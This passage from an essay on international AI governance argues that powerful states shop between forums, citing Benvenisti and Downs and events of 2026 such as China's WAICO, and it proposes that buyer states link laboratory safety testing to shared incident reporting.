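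A more political reply is that powerful states choose the forum that suits them. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs made this argument about international law generally in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007). They wrote that strong states prefer many narrow agreements because these give weaker states fewer chances to trade votes across subjects and build lasting coalitions. A strong state can also leave a forum that goes against it and start another. The Carnegie Endowment admits that a regime complex makes such "forum shopping" easier, especially between rivals like the United States and China.

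The events of 2026 mostly support this reply. The United States rejected a new structure at the UN and raised its worries about AI incidents with China through a private channel. China founded WAICO, of which the United States isn't a member, while presenting itself as a defender of the UN. Non-frontier states have the most votes in the General Assembly, but neither superpower has agreed to let the Assembly bind its laboratories.

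Small states also lose more from having many forums, since few can send specialists to every meeting as the United States can. But competition between forums gives small states some choice. Kerry and colleagues note that rivalry among the leading AI countries encourages them to offer support to poorer ones.

Non-frontier states could reduce forum shopping by linking the bodies. If the states that buy AI products accepted safety tests only from laboratories that also reported incidents to a shared system, a frontier state couldn't join the testing network and skip the reporting. These buyer states could agree on this among themselves without giving either superpower a vote.
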